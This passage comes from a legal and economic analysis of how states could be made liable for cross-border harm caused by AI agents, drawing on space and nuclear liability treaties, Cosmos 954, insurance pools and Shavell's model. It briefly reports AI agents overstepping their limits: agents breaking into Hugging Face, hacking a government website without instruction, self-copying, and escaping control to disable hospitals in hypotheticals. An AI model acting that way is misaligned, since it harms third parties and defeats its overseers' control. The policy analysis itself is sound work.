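The Commission decides whether the claim is valid and how much the launching state should pay. Under Article XIX, its decision is binding only if the parties have agreed to that. Otherwise, they need only consider it in good faith. The Commission must publish its award with reasons, so any refusal to pay would be public. Pedrazzi describes the procedure as a reinforced form of conciliation that comes close to arbitration, and considers the way claims are settled the Convention's main flaw. No state has used a Claims Commission.

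### How states came to answer for private companies

In general international law, a private company's conduct counts as the state's only in narrow circumstances, which is why version 3 of the AI example is so hard for State B. Space law has a much broader rule. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. The state must also authorise and continuously supervise private activities.

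Pedrazzi explains this rule as a compromise. The United States wanted private companies to be free to use space, and the Soviet Union wanted to ban them from it. The treaty allowed companies to operate in space but made their governments responsible for them.

Most lawyers think Article VI attributes private space activity to the state automatically, so a company that violates the treaty puts its state in breach even if officials supervised it well. Pedrazzi has argued for a narrower reading, under which a state could escape responsibility by showing that it had properly authorised and supervised the company.

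This disagreement rarely matters for debris on the ground, because if a company launches from a state's territory, that state is liable under the Liability Convention anyway. It would matter if a company launched from a ship on the high seas. Some authors think the Convention would not apply then, because no state would have launched the object or provided the territory. On the prevailing view, it would apply, because Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty treats the company's launch as its government's own.

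Governments have passed much of the cost on to companies. Perry lists eight countries, among them Britain, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, whose laws let the government recover from the operator what it has paid to foreign victims. Many countries cap the company's share at the amount of insurance it must carry. In the United States, a company must show it can cover probable claims by third parties, up to $500 million, to get a launch licence. The federal government covers roughly the next $3 billion, according to Worthy's *A Defense Attorney's Guide to the Galaxy* (2025).

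Without such laws, the company that caused the accident could leave taxpayers to pay the whole bill. Perry considers this a serious weakness of the Convention, because liability cannot deter a company that does not bear it. A state may also be liable for an object it no longer controls, such as a satellite that has been transferred to a new owner.

### Cosmos 954

The only claim under the Convention concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval reconnaissance satellite carrying a nuclear reactor. It was launched in September 1977, soon went out of control, and broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978. The Soviet Union had not warned Canada. Its ambassador said later that day that any contamination would be insignificant, but searchers found debris in the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the fragments they recovered were radioactive, some at lethal levels.

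The debris injured nobody and hit no buildings, so Canada's claim was for the cost of finding and removing it. The Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) gives the figures:

| | Cost to Canada (C$) | Amount claimed (C$) |
|---|---|---|
| January to April 1978 | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 |
| April to October 1978 | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 |
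| Total | 13,970,143.66 | 6,041,174.70 |

Schwartz and Berlin explain that Canada claimed only its extra costs, leaving out personnel and equipment it would have paid for anyway. It did not ask for interest or for the roughly $3 million that the United States had spent helping.

Canada dated its claim 23 January 1979, just inside the one-year limit. Negotiations did not start until February 1980 and took three rounds. On 2 April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and 21% of what the operation had cost Canada.

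Canada had argued that, under the Convention, the radioactive debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use, and that the clean-up was necessary to limit the harm. It also relied on the Outer Space Treaty and on a general principle of absolute liability for very dangerous activities. Finally, it argued that the satellite had violated Canadian sovereignty merely by entering the country, a claim that Schwartz and Berlin consider extremely weak.

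The settlement resolved none of this. The agreement's three short articles mention neither the Convention nor liability. They provide only that the Soviet Union will pay "in full and final settlement of all matters connected with" the satellite's break-up. The payment therefore looks a lot like an ex gratia one, although the agreement does not call it that.

The main unresolved point is whether "damage" includes the cost of a clean-up when debris has fallen on empty land. The clean-up could be seen as a repair to Canadian territory, which the Convention would cover, or as a purely economic loss, which it probably would not. In 1992 the UN General Assembly supported Canada's position in its principles on nuclear power in space, which provide that compensation should include the cost of search, recovery and clean-up. The principles are not binding, but Pedrazzi thinks they carry great weight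 in interpreting the Convention.

### The Otero family's claim against NASA

On 8 March 2024 a 1.6-pound metal cylinder crashed through the roof of Alejandro and Cindy Otero's house in Naples, Florida. Their son Daniel was in the next room. The cylinder came from a 2.6-tonne pallet of old batteries that NASA had released from the International Space Station three years earlier, expecting it to burn up.

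If the debris had hit a house in Mexico, the Mexican government could have claimed compensation from the United States without proving fault. As Americans, the Oteros had to use the Federal Tort Claims Act, which requires negligence. Their lawyer, Worthy, first asked NASA to apply the Convention's standard anyway, so that Americans would have as much protection as foreigners. The claim also alleged that NASA had miscalculated how much of the pallet would survive. NASA could have replied that its choice of how to dispose of the pallet was a policy decision and therefore immune.

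| Claimant | Claimed | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Otero | $31,200.00 | $12,500.00 |
| Alejandro Otero | $37,680.83 | $10,000.00 |
| Cindy Otero | $15,600.00 | $7,500.00 |
| Home insurer, for repairs | $14,151.22 | $14,151.22 |
| Total | $98,632.05 | $44,151.22 |

NASA offered to settle in November 2024, six months after the family filed its claims, and admitted no fault. The money arrived in 2025, after the family's lawyers asked NASA's inspector general to look into the delay. Worthy thinks public opinion influenced NASA more than the legal arguments did. NASA would have looked bad if it had treated an American family worse than a foreign one. Although the Convention gave the Oteros no rights, it may thus have helped them by giving people a standard for judging NASA.

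### Debris in Kenya, Poland and Canada

Recent incidents have tested other parts of the system, but most have not led to a claim. On 30 December 2024, a metal ring weighing about 500 kilograms fell on Mukuku, a village in southern Kenya. Arnold Agaba, in McGill University's *Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties*, explains that Kenya can use the Convention because it is a party, but must first identify a launching state. Media reports blamed an Indian rocket. Kenya's space agency was still investigating when Agaba wrote in 2025.

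Ugandan investigators concluded that debris which damaged property in Uganda in May 2023 most likely came from the American rocket company SpaceX. Uganda has not joined the Convention, so it would have to rely on the shorter liability rule in the Outer Space Treaty, on general international law, or on American courts.

Neither difficulty arose in Poland, where pieces of a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket fell on a village and damaged property on 19 February 2025. Poland and the United States have both joined the Convention, and the United States is liable for what a private company launches from its territory. Poland could have claimed compensation from the United States without proving that SpaceX was at fault.

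More debris turned up in Canada in 2024, when farmers in Saskatchewan found large pieces of a SpaceX Dragon spacecraft in their fields. The company sent employees to collect them. The pieces had done little or no damage, so Canada had little to claim for. At the end of 2025, Perry still counted Cosmos 954 as the only case in which a state had invoked the Convention.

### Does the rule work, or has nobody tested it?

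Agaba regards Cosmos 954 as one of the most compelling examples of international law working in space, because the Soviet Union paid a Western country during the Cold War. On this view, formal claims are rare because governments know who would have to pay and settle quietly. When the American space station Skylab was about to fall in July 1979, NASA's general counsel said there was "no question" that the United States would pay for any damage. Large pieces landed in Australia, but nobody reported harm and Australia never filed a claim.

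Pedrazzi's view that the Convention "has never really been tested" fits the evidence better. The record seems to be short mainly because debris has done so little harm abroad. Worthy lists two people struck by falling debris, a woman in Oklahoma in 1997 and a six-year-old boy in China in 2002. Both were hit by debris from their own country's launches, so the Convention would not have applied.

Cosmos 954 was also an easy case in several ways. The Soviet Union admitted that the satellite was its own, nobody had died, and C$3 million was a trivial sum for a superpower. Even so, Canada recovered only half of a modest claim. It is hard to tell how much the Convention contributed to the settlement, because states sometimes pay without such a treaty, as the United States did when it paid China more than $30 million for the Belgrade embassy bombing.

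The Convention probably made Canada's claim simpler. Canada never had to show why the satellite failed, which would have required getting design secrets from the Soviet military. That advantage would matter more after a serious accident, because the launching state would have more to hide.

But a serious accident would also give the launching state far more reason to resist. If a rocket destroyed part of a foreign city and the victim state claimed $10 billion, the launching state could dispute the amount, let the year of negotiations run out, and then reject the Commission's award as only a recommendation. Perry thinks this is most likely between adversaries. The claimant would then have only the countermeasures and diplomatic pressure available without the Convention, plus a published award in its favour.

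## What a liability treaty for AI would need

Manifund's *Making AI Labs Accountable*, a funding proposal, argues that commercial space law fits AI well because in both fields private companies can harm people abroad who had no say in the matter. The problem is similar, but most of the space treaty's mechanisms would need substitutes. The treaty depends on launches being public events at known places, and on debris being solid objects that investigators can pick up and examine. An AI agent can run in several countries at once and may leave only logs.

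### AI aboard a space object

The Space Liability Convention already covers some harm caused by AI. If software steers a returning spacecraft into a town abroad, the launching state is absolutely liable for the damage, regardless of who or what was steering. *Space AI* (2025), a survey of the field, finds it unclear how the space treaties apply when an onboard AI system makes an unexpected decision. This uncertainty mainly concerns collisions in orbit, where the claimant has to prove fault. Wedenig (2025), in *The International Responsibility of States for AI-enabled Space Activities*, warns that a state might escape liability for such collisions, but thinks the general law of state responsibility can deal with this without a new treaty.

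Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, would rather amend the Convention, in three ways:

- The term "launching state" would also cover states that procure or control the AI on board, and even private companies.
- A state would be absolutely liable for damage on the ground only if it had not properly certified the AI. Otherwise the claimant would have to prove fault.
- New standards of care, which would vary with how autonomous the system is, would define fault.

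Li would keep the present rule of absolute liability until governments agree on certification standards. The argument for changing it is that it suited a time when governments controlled their spacecraft and victims could not find out what had gone wrong. AI now makes decisions that no government directly controls, and information about space technology is easier to get.

The difficulty of controlling and explaining AI systems seems to be a reason to hold states liable without proof of fault. If even the developers cannot explain why a system did something, a victim abroad has little chance of proving fault. The Soviet Union had lost control of its satellite Cosmos 954 long before it fell, and that was no reason to leave Canada with the cleanup costs.

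None of this helps with an agent that runs in a data centre on the ground. Even if State A ran it on a satellite, State B would have to argue that a "space object" caused the hospitals to fail. Lawyers already disagree about whether the Convention covers harm from a faulty navigation signal, which is a similar case.

### Which state launched the model?

Suppose an American company trains a model and publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run a copy. A British firm removes its safeguards and turns it into an agent. A Brazilian company runs the agent on rented computers in Malaysia, and the agent disables a hospital in Kenya.

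| State | Its link to the agent | Why it should pay | Why it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Its company trained the model | It could have required tests before release | The safeguards worked when the model left |
| Britain | Its firm removed the safeguards | Its firm created much of the danger | No government may have known |
| Brazil | Its company ran the agent | Its company chose the task and could have watched | The company may have bought an ordinary product |
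| Malaysia | It hosts the computers | It can have them switched off | The owner may not know what customers run |

If the treaty copied the space rule, each of the four states would be liable for the whole loss, and Kenya could claim it from any of them. States that launch a satellite together can agree beforehand how to divide the compensation, but these four governments may never have heard of one another's companies. Malaysia might well refuse to join a treaty that could make it pay for a disaster because somebody rented a computer there for an hour.

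Tran thinks it may be nearly impossible to decide where to place liability in such a fragmented industry. The decision would be easier if a treaty covered only the most capable models, because few companies can train them. The developer's state and the state of whoever ran the agent could then be jointly liable, and the host state could be liable only if it ignored a request to shut the agent down.

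In a model bill for US states, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, makes a similar case for holding developers liable without fault. It compares advanced AI to other abnormally dangerous activities, arguing that reasonable care cannot remove its danger and that a few companies profit from it.

The treaty would also have to base a state's liability on the developer's nationality, not just the place of training. Otherwise a company could avoid the treaty by training its models in a country that hasn't joined, much as shipowners register ships under flags of convenience.

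State A's most obvious reply to any claim would be that the agent acted on its own. According to Srinivasan (2026) in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, a California statute in force since January 2026 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. A treaty could include the same clause.

### What would identify a model?

A separate treaty, in force since 1976, requires states to register their space objects. Governments could also register AI models, listing the developer, the training date and a digital fingerprint of the weights. But the fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single weight, and several models may contribute to the same harm.

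*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an invented story. A man lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents tell the man that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

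One proposal is a new kind of company, run by AI systems but owned by identifiable humans. Every action the company takes would need a digital certificate that can be traced to its owners, and the law would not attribute actions without one to the company. This could work well for contracts and payments, where the other side can insist on seeing the certificate. But an agent can shut down a power grid without anyone accepting its certificate. A rule against renting out large amounts of computing power without seeing a certificate would help more there, because the agent needs computers to run on.

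Real incidents suggest that tracing is possible but slow. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) lists several more cases, including an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government website without being instructed to.

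OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged several of these incidents. A government would have far less reason to admit that its cyber agency had caused a similar incident, so a register would help least in version 1, where State A's own agency runs the agent.

### Which losses, and whose misuse?

Suppose State B's $100 billion of losses consists of $12 billion for deaths, injuries and ruined equipment, $8 billion for restoring data and systems, and $80 billion for production that undamaged businesses lost. Only the $12 billion is clearly covered by the space treaty's definition of damage. Revised nuclear treaties, discussed below, also cover the cost of reasonable preventive measures, which for AI might include disconnecting a hospital before the agent reaches it. Even these treaties would probably exclude most of the $80 billion.

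Governments would be wary of covering lost production, because one software fault can stop work in many countries at once. They could compromise by covering it only where an AI agent disables essential services, and only up to a fixed sum.

The treaty would also need a minimum level of harm for claims. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. That harm crossed a border, but two governments should hardly need to settle it. A threshold such as ten deaths or $500 million in damage would exclude such cases. The time limit for claims should be longer than the space treaty's one year, since an AI agent could lie dormant in a network. Under the revised Paris Convention on nuclear liability, people have 30 years to claim for injuries and generally ten for property damage.

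Misuse is a harder case for a treaty. Under the Space Liability Convention, if criminals sabotaged a rocket and it fell on a foreign town, the launching state would still have to pay, because its only defence concerns the conduct of the victim's side. The same rule for AI would make the United States pay whenever anyone used an American model for a serious attack abroad. This is defensible if the developer runs the model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and cut users off.

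A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control permanently. If its state remained liable for everything that followed, few member states would allow companies to publish capable models. If liability ended as soon as somebody else modified the model, developers could escape it by publishing. The treaty could make the developer's state pay only for misuse that proper testing would have revealed before release. But then State B would have to prove what counted as proper testing, and absolute liability was supposed to avoid such arguments about fault.

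### The three versions under an absolute rule

Suppose both states have joined a treaty modelled on the Space Liability Convention. Each member is absolutely liable for serious harm caused abroad by AI agents that its agencies or companies develop or run. The treaty does not cap compensation, and a claims commission can recommend awards but not enforce them.

| What State B must do | Version 1: State A's agency | Version 2: a contractor | Version 3: a private company |
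|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the conduct was State A's own | Was already easy | No longer needed | No longer needed |
| Show that State A broke a duty | No longer needed | No longer needed | No longer needed |
| Trace the agent and prove it caused the harm | Still needed, with mostly secret evidence | Still needed, with some secret evidence | Still needed, mostly from company records |
| Get a binding decision | Only if State A agrees | Only if State A agrees | Only if State A agrees |
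| Collect the money | Still hard | Still hard | Still hard |

The treaty would change the outcome most in version 3. Today, State A might owe nothing if it had regulated the company sensibly, but under the treaty it would owe all covered losses. Its own law could let it recover that money from the company. If the treaty covered only deaths, injuries and physical damage, the company's $20 billion would cover the whole $12 billion. If it covered all losses, taxpayers would have to pay $80 billion.

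State immunity would not affect State B's claim before the commission, but it would still protect State A from the families' own lawsuits. It would also protect most of State A's property if State A refused to pay.

Governments would probably also insist on excluding armed conflict. The treaty would then not help the families in Minab, even if AI did choose the school as a target.

### What nuclear law does differently

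The treaties on nuclear accidents make the operator responsible for compensation first and the state second. The two main ones are the Paris Convention of 1960, mostly for western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to all countries. Under both, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable without proof of fault and must hold insurance or other financial security. Under a rule lawyers call channelling, nobody else is liable to the victims, not even a supplier whose faulty part caused the accident.

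Channelling gives victims one defendant and lets a single insurer cover the risk. It can also protect whoever was to blame, and Tran reports that Germany and Austria contested it for this reason when governments drafted the Paris Convention. For AI, much would depend on which party was made liable, because the business that runs an AI agent might be a start-up with ten employees, whereas a reactor operator is usually a large company.

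The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also divides the cost into layers. The European figures in the table come from Tran, and the US figures come from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance.

| Layer | Paris Convention and its supplement | Price-Anderson Act |
|---|---|---|
| First | At least €700 million from the operator's insurance | About $500 million from insurers |
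| Second | €500 million from the state where the plant is | About $13 billion from all reactor operators together |
| Third | €300 million from the member states together | The federal government |

The European layers add up to €1.5 billion, less than 2% of State B's losses. Some countries, such as Germany, make operators liable without limit, but an operator can pay only what it has. The first two American layers would cover about 13.5% of those losses. Beyond them, Congress has promised only to decide what further compensation is needed, so the third layer doesn't commit it to covering the rest.

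Nuclear law deals much better with immunity. Under the nuclear conventions, claims normally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened. A state sued there cannot claim immunity from jurisdiction, and other member states must generally enforce the judgment. If State A's agency counted as an operator under a similar AI treaty, the families could sue it without needing an exception to immunity, though probably only in State A, where the agent started. The nuclear conventions leave immunity from execution in place, but they rely on insurance and public funds for compensation, so victims should seldom need to seize state property.

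### Why nobody claimed for Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours, and the outside world found out two days later, after a power station in Sweden detected the fallout. Governments across Europe restricted the sale of milk, vegetables and meat. Some British sheep farms remained under restrictions until 2012. Several governments considered a claim against the Soviet Union or reserved the right to make one, but none made a formal claim.

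The states affected by the Chernobyl accident had no treaty to rely on, because the Soviet Union had joined neither nuclear liability convention. Under general international law, they would have had to show that the Soviet Union had breached a duty. Its failure to warn them was a fairly strong ground, but they would also have needed to prove that a warning would have reduced their losses. Many of those losses came from their own food restrictions, which the Soviet Union could call excessive because they differed from country to country. The Soviet Union also did not accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over such disputes.

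Britain, France, Sweden and West Germany all ran reactors themselves, so any rule they established against the Soviet Union could later apply to them. That risk may have deterred them from claiming compensation more than the legal difficulties did. Countries with large AI companies or active cyber agencies would have the same reason not to claim for a foreign AI accident.

The Soviet Union had paid Canada for the crash of its satellite Cosmos 954 only five years earlier. Canada could rely on a treaty that did not require it to prove a broken duty, though it claimed much less money.

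Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments agreed on a treaty requiring early warning of nuclear accidents. They took until 1988 to agree to link the Paris and Vienna conventions, so that victims in one group of countries could claim for an accident in the other, and until 1997 to agree on a large increase in the Vienna Convention's minimum liability. A duty to warn other countries about an escaped AI agent might also be much easier to negotiate than a duty to pay.

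### Pools, guarantees and insurance

The International Law Commission's 2006 principles on the allocation of loss follow the nuclear pattern, in which the operator pays first, then industry funds, then the state. They define the operator as the person in command or control of the activity when the incident occurs. In the example, nobody controls the agent by the time it reaches the hospitals, so an AI treaty would have to define the operator as whoever last controlled it.

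The principles also recommend that foreign victims have remedies in the state of origin at least as good as those of local victims. In version 1 this might give them nothing, because government immunity could leave local victims without a remedy too. Like the Commission's articles on prevention, the principles concern activities that cause harm through their physical consequences, and software may not cause harm that way.

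Tran draws on a wider range of schemes, including an international programme that compensated people in poorer countries for serious vaccine injuries during the COVID-19 pandemic without requiring proof of fault. Victims of AI harm could apply to a similar pooled fund even if nobody could tell which of several companies was responsible. Tran does not propose a specific institution, and doubts that taxpayers should finance one for an industry that keeps its profits. The case for public money is stronger where the government deploys the AI or works closely with the developer, as in versions 1 and 2.

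In version 3, other AI companies could pay instead. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes "shared residual liability", modelled on the associations through which American insurers pay claims against a failed insurer. The company would pay its $20 billion, and its competitors would share the rest.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes making the government the insurer. Developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to buy a government indemnity for each training run, priced according to the run's risk. If a run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the fee should be about $100 million.

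Somebody has to estimate that chance, and the developers, who know most about it, would want a low estimate. Trout would survey many experts, including the developers, with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will say. The method pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted, which makes honesty the best strategy if most of the others are honest. The government could leave out a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee.

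The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with many backers. Under the standard version, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project would get $16 million if four developers each gave $1 million, but only $4 million if one developer gave $4 million.

Experts' honest estimates can still be wrong. The Oxford post cites a 2023 survey in which the median expert put the chance of an extinction-level event from AI at 5%, while a tenth put it at 25% or more. Fees based on such estimates would vary widely. Trout's programme is also national, so a treaty would have to require each member to run a similar one and to pay foreign victims from it.

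| Design | Who pays in version 3 | Main weakness for State B |
|---|---|---|
| Space-style treaty | State A | Nobody can force State A to pay |
| Nuclear-style treaty | The company's insurer, then public funds | The funds would probably be far too small |
| 2006 principles | The company, then an industry fund, then State A | They are only recommendations |
| Shared residual liability | The company, then its competitors | It does not cover State A's own agencies |
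| Trout's programme | State A, partly from developers' fees | State A's law must include foreign victims |

State B would do best under a combination of absolute liability and a fund that developers paid into beforehand. The fund would provide some money quickly, and absolute liability would make State A responsible for the rest.

### What current AI treaties and drafts contain

No AI treaty so far makes states liable to one another for harm. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. It requires parties to make remedies available for human rights violations caused by AI systems, and to address risks from both public bodies and private companies.

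The Convention does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although they must still respect international law. State A would say that its cyber agency falls under one of these exclusions. The Convention also excludes most research on systems not yet in use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. This is awkward because part of the current debate is about agents that cause harm during testing, as Jahangir (2026) explains in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

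The European Union withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability that would have helped victims sue companies and other users of AI in national courts. Jahangir reports renewed calls for such a law.

Drafts from researchers concentrate on preventing a disaster:

- Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a general treaty with more specific protocols. The topics they suggest include public safety, military AI and the sharing of benefits, but not liability. A body to settle disputes could perhaps take on compensation.
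- Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, looks at how complaints and enforcement could hold those who misuse AI to account.
- Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals made since 2023 and recommend a treaty under which audits of very large models could lead to a pause in development.
- *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban superintelligence, meaning AI capable of destroying humanity. A state that broke the ban could face inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attacks on its AI hardware.

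A treaty against extinction can reasonably leave out compensation, since nobody would be left to claim it, but these proposals would also benefit from a compensation rule for smaller disasters. The last draft tells states to minimise harm to civilians when they attack a data centre, but its article on such attacks does not specify who pays if they hit the wrong building.

### Would states sign, and should they?

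The most likely reason a liability treaty would fail is that the United States and China would not join it. Tran expects their rivalry to make any liability agreement hard to negotiate, since each would worry about falling behind the other. LawAI's *Treaty-Following AI* adds that governments may object to intrusive monitoring of how they use AI agents.

A liability treaty needs less monitoring than a ban because it applies only after harm has occurred, so inspectors do not have to watch data centres in advance. The superpowers signed the Space Liability Convention during the Cold War, but they expected the bills to be small and nobody could force them to pay. A country that leads in AI might expect to cause more harm than it suffers, but a foreign AI agent could still disable its hospitals and power grids, which is the best argument for joining.

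Other countries could start without them. A group of states with large markets could let a foreign developer sell advanced models there only if its government had joined the treaty or the developer had paid into a compensation fund. This would not affect a foreign cyber agency, but it could raise much of the money needed for version 3.

Rules on evidence in the treaty would help answer the objection that a liability rule is pointless if nobody can trace the harm. Members could have to keep logs for their most capable agents and hand them to the claims commission after a serious incident. If a member refused, the commission could draw its own conclusions, much as the International Court of Justice did about the mines in Albanian waters in the *Corfu Channel* case. Some agents would still be untraceable, and only a pooled fund would help their victims.

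There is also a moral objection that a treaty allowing states to do dangerous things as long as they pay afterwards might seem to put a price on other people's lives. Insurance can make this worse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that American government schemes for terrorism and nuclear accidents charge roughly flat rates, so careful companies pay about as much as careless ones. Partly because of such worries, Congress phased out the nuclear indemnity and made the industry carry more of the risk.

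The treaty could say that payment does not make an unlawful act lawful. State B could then accept compensation and still demand that State A stop running the agent. Risk-based fees would solve part of the problem with insurance. But for some risks, no payment would be acceptable or even possible. As Trout notes, governments are also judgment-proof when the danger is human extinction, so addressing that danger requires limits on what states and companies may build.

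## Whether liability would make a state in a race more careful

A treaty that made State A pay for AI disasters might also prevent some of them, if the prospect of paying led State A to take more care. Economists have a standard analysis of this for companies, and it needs only a few changes to apply to governments.

### Shavell's model

In Shavell's model of the judgment-proof problem, someone runs a risky activity and chooses how much care to take. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar of care helps less than the one before. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident, and h the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society minimises the total of

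x + p(x)h

At that level, one more dollar of care would reduce expected harm by exactly one dollar.

Suppose the law makes the injurer pay for any accident, whoever was at fault, but the injurer owns only y, which is less than h. A risk-neutral injurer will minimise x + p(x)y instead. Each dollar spent on care then reduces the injurer's expected payment by less than it reduces the expected harm, so the injurer takes too little care. Shavell shows that people with very few assets take no care, and that above that level care rises with wealth.

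Limited assets also encourage people to start dangerous activities. In one of Shavell's examples, an electricity company with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

The problem is smaller under a fault-based rule, where the injurer pays only when at fault. An injurer who takes proper care then never pays, whereas under strict liability care only makes a payment less likely. So even someone who could not cover the whole loss may find proper care worth its cost. But a careful injurer does not pay for the accidents that still happen, and so may engage in the activity too much.

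### A precaution worth taking

Shavell's injurers always pay as much as they can, and they pay with their own money. A state may escape payment although it has the money, and its officials would be spending taxpayers' money. Two more factors are therefore needed to estimate how much the prospect of payment matters to whoever makes the decision:

chance of harm × chance of having to pay × the smaller of harm and assets × weight given to the money

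The weight is 1 for an owner who bears the full financial loss, and less than 1 for an official who would rather not waste public money but has other priorities.

Suppose an AI agent has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion of harm abroad. A $1 billion precaution would cut the chance to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $5 billion to $1 billion, so the precaution is worth four times its cost. The table shows how much the precaution would save each of three decision-makers who are absolutely liable.

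| Who decides | Chance of having to pay | Most they would pay | Weight given to the money | Saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company with $20 billion | 100% | $20 billion | 1 | $0.8 billion |
| A rich state that can usually avoid paying | 10% | $100 billion | 1 | $0.4 billion |
| A rich state that is certain to pay | 100% | $100 billion | One fifth | $0.8 billion |

All three would skip the precaution, because it costs $1 billion, which is more than it would save them. A state that could usually avoid paying and whose officials counted public money at one fifth of its value would save only $80 million by taking the precaution.

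The last row assumes that officials count the full cost of the precaution but discount the compensation. This is plausible if their own programme would pay for the precaution this year, while a later government would pay the compensation from general taxation. If they discounted both equally, the precaution would seem to cost $0.2 billion and save $0.8 billion, so they would take it.

A fault-based rule would do somewhat better here. If a tribunal treated this precaution as proper care, taking it would remove all liability, including for the remaining 1% chance. The company and the state that is certain to pay would each save $1 billion and just break even. This is a reason not to copy the space treaty's absolute liability, but only if the tribunal can tell what proper care is, which is hard with a new technology.

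Some precautions limit the damage instead of preventing the accident. A shutdown system that cut the harm from $100 billion to $50 billion would save the company nothing, since it would lose its $20 billion either way. The state with a 10% chance of paying would save $0.25 billion. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find that a cap on payment and a reduced chance of payment affect incentives differently, and may partly offset each other when both occur.

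In theory, a court could correct for a low chance of payment by awarding more. *An Economic Analysis of State and Individual Responsibility under International Law* (Posner and Sykes, 2006) explains that if victims can trace only half of a company's accidents to it, doubling the damages restores its incentive to take care. For a state with a 10% chance of paying for $100 billion in harm, the award would have to be ten times the harm, or $1 trillion. But a state that could refuse to pay $100 billion would have even more reason to refuse to pay $1 trillion.

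### The prize for winning

Suppose the precaution also delays State A by two months and lowers its chance of beating a rival to a decisive AI capability from 50% to 49%. If State A's leaders value winning at $500 billion, that percentage point is worth $5 billion to them. Added to the $1 billion State A would spend on the precaution, that makes a total cost of $6 billion, for a $4 billion reduction in expected harm. State A would skip the precaution even if it were certain to pay for all the harm and its officials gave that payment full weight.

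Such a state would take the precaution only if the delay reduced its chance of winning by less than 0.6 percentage points. The $500 billion figure is invented, and the real one might be higher. Leaders who thought losing would threaten their country's survival might accept almost any bill.

Winning the race may also make a state less likely to have to pay compensation. A state that gained a large military advantage could more easily ignore a claims commission, so its leaders might expect to pay only if they lost.

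However, much of what one state gains by winning is what its rival loses. If both states took the precaution and lost two months, each would still have a 50% chance of winning, and they would again sacrifice little for what the precaution achieves. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) describes the same problem among companies. Each company cuts corners because it cannot trust its competitors to be careful, even if all of them would prefer to slow down.

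Friedman's solution is shared residual liability, under which each company might have to help pay for the others' disasters and so would have a reason to watch them. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to agree to pay for the other's accidents. A treaty that made each state pay for its own accidents might still help a little, but only if each believed that the other would have to pay too. Otherwise the more law-abiding state would slow down alone.

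### Do officials care about the bill?

Nobody knows how much weight officials give to compensation. Weil, who wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance for private companies, thinks officials respond more to political incentives than to economic ones. Liability would therefore become a weaker tool if governments nationalised the major AI companies.

Legal scholars had already made this argument about damages for violations of the US Constitution. A factory that has to pay $1,000 for polluting a river will keep polluting only if it gains more than $1,000. A government agency does not work for profit, and the officials who run it do not pay the damages, so they will change their behaviour only if the payment loses them votes or influence. Compensation might even make a harmful programme easier to continue, because it satisfies the people with the most reason to oppose it.

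Posner and Sykes accept that governments do not maximise profits but still expect liability to have some effect. Compensation uses up money that politicians could have spent on projects their supporters want. This hurts politicians especially when the money goes to foreigners, who cannot vote for them. If the victim's government responds with trade sanctions instead, the industries that lose business will complain. Officials also want other governments to trust their promises. Posner and Sykes therefore expect states to take precautions that are "politically cost-effective", though these may not be the ones that do the most good for the money.

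A more hopeful view is that agencies try to keep their liability costs down much as companies do. Posner and Sykes call this an "optimistic conjecture", because they knew of no evidence for it. It is less likely in the United States, where the Judgment Fund pays most awards and the agency that caused the harm usually keeps its budget. International awards can also come long after the officials responsible have left office, as in the case about Uganda's war.

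Posner and Sykes think liability works best where a government can monitor its own staff. An army that has to pay for war crimes will probably train its soldiers better. But they doubt the prospect of paying would affect whether a government goes to war or how many troops it sends. If they are right, liability might lead State A's cyber agency to test its agents more thoroughly and keep better logs, but it would probably not persuade State A's leaders to leave the race.

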